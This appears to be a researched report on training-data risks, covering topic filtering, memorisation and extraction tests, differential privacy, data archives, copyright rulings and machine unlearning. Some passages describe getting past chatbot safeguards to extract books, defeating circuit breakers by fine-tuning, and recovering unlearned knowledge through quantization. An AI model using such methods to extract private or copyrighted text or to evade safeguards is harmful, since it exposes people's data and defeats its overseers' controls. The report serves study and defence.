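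In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching off the module for a subject had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. One training run could therefore replace five filtered models. This would suit a company that wants to restrict access to knowledge, but it wouldn't help one that wants to hold less text, because the company must still collect all of the text and train on it. Anyone who obtained the complete model would also have the restricted knowledge.

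### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was included with the question. Many AI agents can search the web, so they could find such a passage themselves.

Circuit breaking is a safeguard that alters a trained model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal processing. Adding it made the models worse at using dangerous passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages.

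How much this matters depends on what the model adds to what a person could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring for a highly capable agent, which could search for many papers and combine them. Filtering therefore limits what a model can recall more than what it can work out from text it is given. A company that runs its own model could benefit from this by leaving specialist knowledge out of training and giving approved users a searchable database instead.

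### Larger models

All these filtering experiments used small models. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to train by the standard approximation, roughly 1/20,000 of the compute for the largest run that Mohri and colleagues cite. A filter that works at this scale might fail on a model that learns more from each document.

Newer work partly answers this objection. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. Rathi and Radford found the same for medicine. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. Larger models evidently did not make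 up for the missing text by reasoning from the rest.

These trends come from models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether bigger models, which need fewer examples to learn something, will require more thorough filters. If so, a few documents that slip through could matter more. The web's many languages also make filtering harder, since a blocklist of English terms will miss a paper in Korean. Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering works better for entire fields of science than for narrow topics within them.

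The best evidence from a near-frontier model comes from reducing the text on a subject, a much weaker measure than removing it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, and Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. They compared gpt-oss with a different OpenAI model of similar general ability, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the result fits the opt-out study, where the remaining pages made up for the missing ones.

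### Can synthetic text fill the gap?

Regulators suggest that developers replace personal data with synthetic text where they can. The studies described here offer only indirect evidence on how well that would work. Roland and colleagues trained a tiny model entirely on synthetic children's stories, but they tested it on more stories of the same kind, so the result doesn't measure general knowledge. The BETR study's pool included machine-written paraphrases, but these supplemented real pages and had to be produced from originals.

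Two failed experiments suggest that synthetic text can differ from real text in ways that matter. To choose a classifier, Chen and colleagues tested several on synthetic documents, and a large model given written instructions for judging each document did best. But when they used it to double-check another classifier's decisions on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without a filter. The researchers suspect that the real documents were too unlike the synthetic ones.

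O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite dangerous biology papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would be harder to teach the truth. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers think that even incorrect text made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A developer who replaces sensitive documents with synthetic ones would therefore need to test what the replacements teach. Reading them may not be enough, because generated text can pass on traits that content filters cannot see, a problem that Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) examine in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*

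Legal and privacy questions about a model's training data also extend to the synthetic text it generates. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text from the Common Pile because nobody has established whether a person can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. A developer who trains only on synthetic text may never collect a forum post, but the company that built the generator probably did, and the generator could repeat personal details it memorised.

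## Does training on more data make a model leak more?

Training a model of the same size on more text usually makes it memorise less of each document. However, models memorise text that is repeated many times, and some very unusual text, much more thoroughly than the rest, and larger models memorise more than smaller ones. Cutting the training set may therefore reduce leakage or increase it, depending on which text remains and how often the model is trained on it.

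### How researchers measure leakage

Information about a document counts as memorised only if the model could not have predicted it from general patterns in similar text. Extraction recovers the text itself, while membership inference reveals only that the document was in the training data. That can still be harmful if the document is, say, a post in a support group for people with a particular illness.

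The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable token, so each passage either passes or fails. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the 50 correct tokens:

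*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if every token had a probability of 90%, *p* would be only about 0.5%. The researchers count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Models rarely assign such high probabilities to ordinary prose unless they have memorised it.

The simplest form of membership inference uses the model's loss. A model tends to have a lower loss on its training text than on similar new text, so the attacker picks a cut-off and guesses that any text with a loss below it was in the training set.

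A model can also output a training passage that it hasn't memorised. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that output alone doesn't prove memorisation, since a model may correctly answer a sum it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that output is good evidence if researchers run the same test on similar text the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. If *k* of *N* unseen passages score at least as high as the training passage, the chance that an unseen passage would do so well is about (1 + *k*)/(*N* + 1).

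A model can reproduce a short passage by chance, even if it never saw the passage in training. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, for 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the training passages but also 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. With 50 tokens, chance hardly matters. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotes, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated.

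### How much a model can memorise

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured this memorisation in bits, based on how far a trained model could compress each string. A model that gives a string probability *p* can compress it to −log₂ *p* bits. A random string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to write down, so if a trained model can compress it to 4 bits, the model has memorised the other 700.

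As the number of training strings grew, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised this limit only slightly, from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

Ordinary text is harder to measure because a model can predict much of it from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues call this part generalisation, or intended memorisation. To separate it from unintended memorisation, they compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text. For a given passage, the unintended memorisation is roughly

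log₂(*p*_model / *p*_reference)

or zero if the reference model predicts the passage better. Suppose the reference model gives somebody's phone number a probability of one in a billion, and the tested model gives it one in ten. The tested model has then memorised about 27 bits about that number.

The capacity figure gives a rough estimate of how much a commercial model can store per token of training data. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.002 bits per token. At that rate, the gardener's 200-token post would get about 0.4 bits, less than the one bit needed to record the answer to a yes-or-no question.

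But models don't memorise all their training data equally. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so the same 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 800 million of them exactly. No real model would use its whole capacity for phone numbers, but a model that memorises very little of its data on average still has room for a great many complete secrets. The capacity figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to one 400 times as large is an extrapolation.

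On real text, models memorised individual passages until they roughly reached their capacity. After that, more data led them to learn general patterns and memorise less about each passage. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, also became harder. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a training set nine times as large reduced the attack's score from 0.96 to 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Morris and colleagues predict that the loss-based attack will fail on the average document once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example would have trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

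This protects the gardener from a stranger who wants to know whether her post was in the training data, but it also makes it harder for her to find out.

### Adding text can dilute the rest

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of dataset size directly. The researchers inserted biographies, book passages, chat logs and test questions, each between 1 and 256 times, into 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on these datasets. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger dataset memorised an inserted text less well. Memorisation depended on how common the text was relative to the rest of the data, so the researchers advise developers to dilute sensitive text by training on more data.

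That advice conflicts with data minimisation, and it works only if the extra text doesn't include more copies of the sensitive part. Suppose a developer goes from five crawls to fifty, and the forum post appears in every one. The dataset and the number of copies both grow tenfold, so the post makes up the same share of the data. The larger dataset also includes people who weren't in the smaller one, and who now face some risk too.

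Developers who gather more text often train a bigger model on it, and a bigger model can memorise more. Dilution is therefore a good reason to expect a model of fixed size to leak less per document, but it is little help in predicting how two generations of a company's models will compare.

### The text that models memorise most

A model can memorise far more of one book than another. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The researchers got it to generate an almost exact copy of the Harry Potter book from the first few words. For most of the 200 books, they could extract less than 2% of the text.

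The table shows the share of two novels that lies in passages a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The newer of the two Llama models memorised more of Harry Potter, even though the models are nearly the same size and Meta trained the newer one on far more text. Dilution alone should have led to less memorisation. Meta may have included more copies of the book or made more passes over it, but outsiders rarely know how a developer used each source.

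Repetition explains why a model can sometimes complete passages from a book it was not trained on. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could complete a few passages from one of them. These were quotations that also appear all over the web, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama.

A model can memorise rare text even if it appears only once in the dataset. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from a dataset of mostly English text, then looked at which passages a 20-million-parameter model had memorised best. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. By the same logic, someone who has an unusual name or writes in a language that is rare in the dataset may be more exposed than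 average.

Exact tests also miss passages that a model reproduces with a small change. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find them that takes less computation. They tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia articles from its training data, with the following results.

| What counts as extracted | Share of passages |
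|---|---|
| The model's single most likely continuation is an exact match | 0.61% |
| The exact continuation has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% |
| Continuations with up to five token edits have a combined probability of at least 0.1% | 2.57% |

Few of the matches are likely to be false positives, because the match rate on articles written after the model's training stayed near zero. The gap between the standard test and the broadest one grew with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, the standard test missed 76 passages that the broader test found in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the differences from the original text were in spelling or punctuation, which would do little to protect someone's privacy if the passage were their medical history.

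Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training text, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
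|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most experiments recovered 10% or less of a book, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They used different settings for each system, so the table doesn't rank the systems by how much they memorise. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter but produced more when the researchers started from later chapters. All four systems are now out of date, but the results are still good evidence that a commercial model can hold a whole book and that a refusal doesn't prove the text is absent.

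### Which reductions help?

Deduplication has the clearest support because it removes the repetition that causes much of the memorisation. When Morris and colleagues trained on carefully deduplicated text, extraction succeeded less often as the dataset grew, until it worked no better on training passages than on unseen ones. The model could still complete a few passages because they were predictable. This held on average, but unusual text was an exception.

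Privacy and quality can require different kinds of deduplication. FineWeb produced better models when near copies were removed only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years could remain in the dataset dozens of times. A developer concerned about privacy would want to remove those copies too, at least for pages with personal details. Even then, a phone number that appears on a hundred otherwise different pages would remain on all of them.

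Training on a document several times has much the same effect as keeping several copies, so fewer epochs should also reduce leakage. But strict filtering can lead to more repetition. Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model has enough compute to train on 15 trillion tokens. It could use 15 trillion different tokens once, or select the best trillion and use them 15 times. The second choice uses far less text, but raises the model's capacity per distinct token from 0.002 to 0.03 bits. People whose documents the filter removed are safer, but those whose documents remain are probably more exposed. Training on the unfiltered pool may also involve repetition, since it can take about ten passes to outperform filtered text.

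Removing personal details before training is more direct, because a model can't memorise a phone number that appears nowhere in its data. But filters miss some details, and models can infer others. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat logs indirectly revealed things about the people in them, which removing names would not fully prevent.

The order of the training data may also matter. Wei and colleagues inserted sensitive text at different stages of pretraining and found that models could forget text that appeared early and was not repeated. They suggest placing sensitive documents near the start. A developer who knows which documents are sensitive could also leave them out, which is safer if the model can do without them.

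Text that a model reads early in training can also leak. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text containing real email addresses that each appeared once. Up to a third of the addresses they extracted became extractable only some time after the model had read them. The usual trigger was later text that shared part of the address, such as a first name. In one set of experiments, only 10 of 177 such addresses were still extractable after the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training.

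### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that removing the most vulnerable records to reduce leakage can expose records that were previously safe. Attacks tend to succeed on outliers, the records least like the rest. Once a developer removes those, other records become the outliers and are vulnerable to the same attack. For example, removing the only Japanese page from an English dataset might leave a Welsh page as the most unusual text in it.

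Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect with email addresses. When they removed some people's addresses and retrained the model, it memorised other people's addresses. Honouring one person's request for erasure could therefore harm somebody who made no request. This is a reason to test a model again after retraining, rather than assume that removing the data had no other effect.

The same study offers some support for collecting less. Adding more people's email addresses increased the extraction of other addresses by as much as 7.5 times. Wei and colleagues found that extra data dilutes sensitive text, but they compared amounts of general web text. Borkar and colleagues added more personal details of the same kind, and some of these can give a model clues to others. A developer could act on both results by keeping plenty of varied text but removing the email addresses from it. Borkar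 and colleagues studied fine-tuning, though, and the effect may be weaker in pretraining, where personal details are a much smaller part of the data.

### Differential privacy

Choosing which records to remove is difficult if each removal changes the risk to the others. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting the influence of every record. It requires that, for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

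P(the model is in *S*, trained with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(the model is in *S*, trained without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 2, *e*^ε is about 7.4. Ignoring δ, an attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that a record was in the data could then raise that estimate to at most about 7% by studying the model.

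To limit what a model can reveal about any one record, a developer calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined update. The noise hides what any one record contributed, but it also hides some of what the model should learn. The developer therefore needs very large batches of records, so that the noise is small relative to the combined update.

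*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely in this way, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the 100,000 steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. By the standard approximation, training took about a third as much compute as the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 times as many parameters.

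Google tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. The cost in capability was large.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe. Its especially poor score on factual questions makes sense, because a fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to learn when no single document can influence the model much.

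Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning would take less compute, but it would not protect anything the model memorised in pretraining. It can also reduce accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B sorted news stories by topic with 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 75% after private fine-tuning with ε = 3. Relaxing the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised accuracy only to 77%.

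VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Google's training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, the factor of 7.4 becomes *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which offers almost no protection. Somebody who has posted on forums for 20 years would have the same problem, because their posts would span many sequences. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to remove duplicates, and ideally to limit how much text comes from any one person.

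### Is memorised text a copy?

Courts are beginning to decide whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society over song lyrics, a Munich court ruled that both the memorised text inside the model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

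GEMA won a separate case against the music generator Suno in July 2026, and the court ordered the company to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Munich regional court again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in compressed and imperfect form. The comparison fits a song that users can extract from a model better than it fits the thousands of works that leave almost no trace. The Freelance notes that the ruling contradicts a British court's decision in Getty Images' case against the image generator Stability AI.

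Cooper and colleagues think some models may count as derivative works of some of the books they were trained on, although American courts had not accepted this argument when the researchers published their results. They think a court that did accept it could order a company to destroy copies of the model. They also expect the large differences between books to make it hard for authors to sue as a group, since each would need to show that the model had memorised their own work.

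If the German view survives appeal, deleting the library after training would not be enough, and a developer might have to retrain the model without the work or with fewer repetitions of it.

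## What are the risks of storing data that is not used, and the reasons to store it?

A model can't memorise a document it wasn't trained on, but storing the document still carries risks. Someone can steal it, a court can order the developer to hand it over, and keeping it is sometimes unlawful. Developers also have good reasons to keep data, such as finding out why a model misbehaves, but most of those reasons apply to the text used in training and are much weaker for unused text.

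### What the archives contain

Nobody can look through billions of web pages, so auditors take samples. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages archived by Common Crawl. They used software to flag likely personal information, checked the results by hand and used some of the counts to estimate totals for the whole dataset.

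They found credit cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

The auditors searched for résumés and cover letters and could open 3,634 of the images returned. Of these, 805 were legible and seemed real, but the auditors counted only the 168 that matched somebody's online profile or a news story on at least three details, such as job title and city. That count suggests the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. Some of the résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or the birth dates of applicants' children.

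CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by using software to find and blur faces. When Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images, it reported faces in 1,445 where the first had found none. A manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. At that rate, the blurring missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the dataset. Most of these faces are very small and hard to recognise, but some are clear.

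The true numbers are probably higher, because the text searches were mainly in English and the second detector misses faces too. Yet models may not have needed this personal detail. CommonPool's makers had found that models trained on blurred faces performed about as well as models trained on unblurred ones.

Researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of 5 billion images and captions, and its makers took it offline in December 2023. In August 2024 they released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the images that had been detected, but this did not remove the copies of the original that other people had already downloaded. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a developer who stores an unfiltered image crawl takes a serious legal risk even if it never trains on the images.

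Text archives also contain working passwords and access keys. In February 2025, Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, reported nearly 12,000 of them in one Common Crawl archive from December 2024. Many keys follow a fixed pattern, so filters can detect them by format, and their owners can cancel them. Someone whose passport appears in an archive can replace the passport but can't change the date of birth it shows.

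Taking a page off the web doesn't remove it from an archive. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number in CommonPool to a military document that the number's owner had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool had picked up the image of the document from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the number out of the dataset.

### Breaches of training data

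In spring 2026, the start-up Mercor confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026). Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A hacking group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services and is downloaded millions of times a day. The code collected login details and was removed within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

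A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about this claim. Reports that the thieves had obtained clients' datasets were unconfirmed.

Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks of the breach, and Meta paused its work with the company. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor had accumulated applicants' background checks and shared them with partners. Bindley reports that Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

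Mercor's data was private, whereas most pages in a stolen web crawl would still be public. A thief would gain most from pages that their owners had since deleted or put behind a login, and from any private data stored with the crawl. A developer's archive may also be easier to search than the web, particularly if the developer has cleaned the text and sorted it by topic.

### Orders to keep and hand over data

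A court can stop a developer from deleting data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

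These were users' conversations rather than pretraining data, but a training archive can also be evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, so deleting data on a regular schedule before any dispute arises is much safer than deleting it afterwards. Not collecting the data is safer still, because a court cannot order a company to preserve data it never had.

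### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The book authors' lawsuit against Anthropic shows that storage can be unlawful even when training is lawful. Anthropic argued that it had copied books for a single use, training. The authors argued that it had also copied them to build a permanent library, which needed its own justification. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that these were separate uses.

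He then applied the four factors of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarises his conclusions, shown here.

| Factor | Copies used for training | Bought books, scanned for the library | Pirated books kept in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | For fair use | For | Against |
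| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Training was fair use because it turned the books into something very different, and because the authors did not claim that Claude had given users any infringing text. Alsup noted that such a claim would make this a different case. The scanned books were acceptable because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought, and Anthropic did not share the files outside the company.

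Anthropic had no such excuse for keeping the pirated books. It kept them even after deciding never to train on them again, and hundreds of engineers could open them. Alsup contrasted this with Google's book-scanning project, in which Google and the university libraries worked hard to keep their copies secure.

The ruling also treats necessity differently for training and for storage. The plaintiffs argued that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books. Alsup replied that training takes so much text that using any one book was about as reasonable as using the next. That reasoning doesn't require each book to make a measurable difference to the model, which no single document does. But he wrote that for a library of every book that might one day be useful, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much". Copyright law has no principle of data minimisation, but his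 objection to the library is close to the data protection argument against keeping personal data just in case.

Deleting the books sooner might not have made Anthropic's downloads lawful. Alsup doubted that downloading a pirated book could be lawful even if a company used it for training and discarded it immediately, though he did not need to decide this. He also cited an earlier case about a search engine that copied full-size images from websites, made small versions and immediately deleted the full-size copies. Prompt deletion may therefore help a developer who copies open web pages more than one who downloads pirated books.

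The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, so other courts are free to disagree with it. In July 2026, the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees. The law allows up to $150,000 in damages per work, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Because damages are counted per work, the potential cost of an unlawful archive grows with every work in it.

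Anthropic stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirate collections covered by the settlement. The 2025 ruling found that it had trained some models on portions of them, presumably models used only for research. In effect, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for downloading and keeping books that, by its own account, it had not used to train its commercial models.

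Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies. One author asked the court to order the deletion of AI models too, but the court held that this went beyond the settlement. Authors can still sue over anything Anthropic's models output and over the company's future conduct. Several people have appealed against the settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

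### Reasons to keep the data

A developer needs the same text in the same order to repeat a training run exactly. A list of web addresses is not enough, because pages disappear. CommonPool, for example, is distributed as a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. When Hong and colleagues did this, 21.4% of the downloads failed, although every image had been available about two years earlier. If links continued to fail at that rate, about 45% would no longer work after five years. For text from Common Crawl, a developer can instead record each page's position in the archive, which works for as long as Common Crawl keeps the file.

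Stored training data also helps researchers investigate a model that behaves strangely. Unlike a written summary of the dataset, it lets them search for documents that might have caused the behaviour, or use data attribution to estimate which ones did. If they find one page planted to poison the model, they can look for similar pages and check which other models were trained on them.

A developer may also need the data to retrain a model. If a court or regulator orders the developer to remove one work, it needs the rest of the training set to build a replacement model.

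Records of what data was used can also be important evidence. Anthropic argued that its pirated copies were reasonably necessary for training, but it resisted saying which ones it had used and took back a spreadsheet that listed what had gone into its training mixes. Alsup held the missing information against the company, because anyone who claims fair use has to prove it. The spreadsheet would have helped to supply that information, and a company can keep such a record without keeping the books themselves.

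The same is true of most legal duties to document data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to document where the data came from and how they selected it, but it doesn't require them to store every page.

The need to answer erasure requests is a weaker reason to keep data than it first appears. If the gardener asks a developer to delete her forum post, a searchable archive makes the post easier to find. But the EDPB notes in its 2026 guidelines that a company need not keep extra information just to answer such requests if its processing doesn't require it to identify people. If the developer had deleted the archive, there would be no stored post to erase, but the developer might also be unable to tell the gardener whether a model had been trained on her post.

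These arguments do little to justify keeping the text that a filter rejected. A developer might want that text to apply a better filter later, but can often get it again from Common Crawl. It might also want to check what the filter rejected, but a sample would be enough for that. If one in 10,000 rejected documents was a certain kind of useful page that the filter should have kept, a random sample of a million would contain about 100 of them. By comparison, Olmo 3's developers rejected or left out nearly 250 billion documents.

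### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting an archive doesn't change the models already trained on it. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular documents from a trained model.

The only sure way to remove documents from a trained model is to train it again without them, which is very expensive for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. A developer splits the training data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This method doesn't suit large language models well, because they benefit from learning from all the data together. Both methods also require the developer to keep the rest of the training data,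 so a company that has deleted everything to protect privacy can't use either.

Approximate methods instead adjust the finished model, typically by training it to predict the unwanted text less well, as Glarou and Jaggi did during pretraining. This takes far less compute than retraining, but the developer still needs a copy of the unwanted text or something similar.

It is also hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or merely stopped producing it. Fine-tuning can bring suppressed knowledge back, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge without further training by storing the model's parameters with less precision, which companies routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their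 other abilities showed, on average, 21% of the unwanted knowledge before the change in precision and 83% after it.

Regulators don't yet rely on unlearning. The EDPB says that unlearning might replace retraining or output filters if it could one day guarantee the deletion of specific data. For now, a developer who wants to be confident that a model doesn't contain a document should leave that document out of the training data.

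### Keeping part of the data

Developers don't have to choose between keeping everything and deleting everything.

| What the developer keeps | What it can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes (short fingerprints) of documents | Check whether a known document was in the data, or block it from a later crawl | A small change to the document usually changes the fingerprint |
| A list of sources and dates | Tell people where the data came from, and try to collect it again | Pages disappear, and the list can lead others to sensitive ones |
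| The full text, with restricted access | Investigate and retrain models | A thief or a court can still obtain everything |
| The full text, until a fixed date | Investigate and retrain models until then | Problems may appear later, and a lawsuit can delay deletion |

Hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, hashes of all 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started from would fill about 8 terabytes, while the text of a single Common Crawl archive takes up 360 tebibytes. Hashes are especially useful for material that nobody should store. LAION cleaned its dataset by comparing it with lists of links and hashes from child protection organisations, so it didn't need its own collection of abuse images.

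A hash doesn't always hide the data it was computed from. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so an attacker can compute the hash of every one and see which match the stored hashes. The gardener's whole post would be much harder to guess, but anyone who already had an exact copy could use the hashes to confirm that it was in the dataset.

The EDPB suggests making the public list of sources searchable and dated where possible. That would help people find out whether their data was collected, but it could also help someone looking for sensitive pages. Users have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times, so its makers can't withdraw a link from every copy. Captions also stay in CommonPool's list after the images have gone.

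A list of links can leave people unsure whom to ask for help. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION stored only links. But an advantage of links over copies is that the owner of a page can still withdraw it. Of the downloads that failed for Hong and colleagues, 19% failed because the website refused access. A developer with its own copy could have kept using those images.

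Restricting access to an archive reduces the number of people who can misuse it or lose their login details. It would also have dealt with one of Alsup's criticisms of Anthropic's library, though it would not have made the pirated books lawful. The attack on LiteLLM is a reason to go further and keep the archive on a separate system from engineers' everyday tools, because one compromised tool can expose anything its users can access.

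Deletion dates apply another principle of the GDPR, storage limitation, under which organisations should not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. The EDPB advises developers to delete or anonymise unnecessary personal data as soon as possible. It adds that scraped data becomes harder to keep accurate the longer a developer stores it.

A developer can set different deletion dates for different data. It could delete rejected text after checking the filter, keep a small random sample with personal details removed, and store the training set for as long as the model is in use. This would delete most of the crawl but still let the developer investigate or retrain the model.

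## Does a larger crawl make a model easier to poison?

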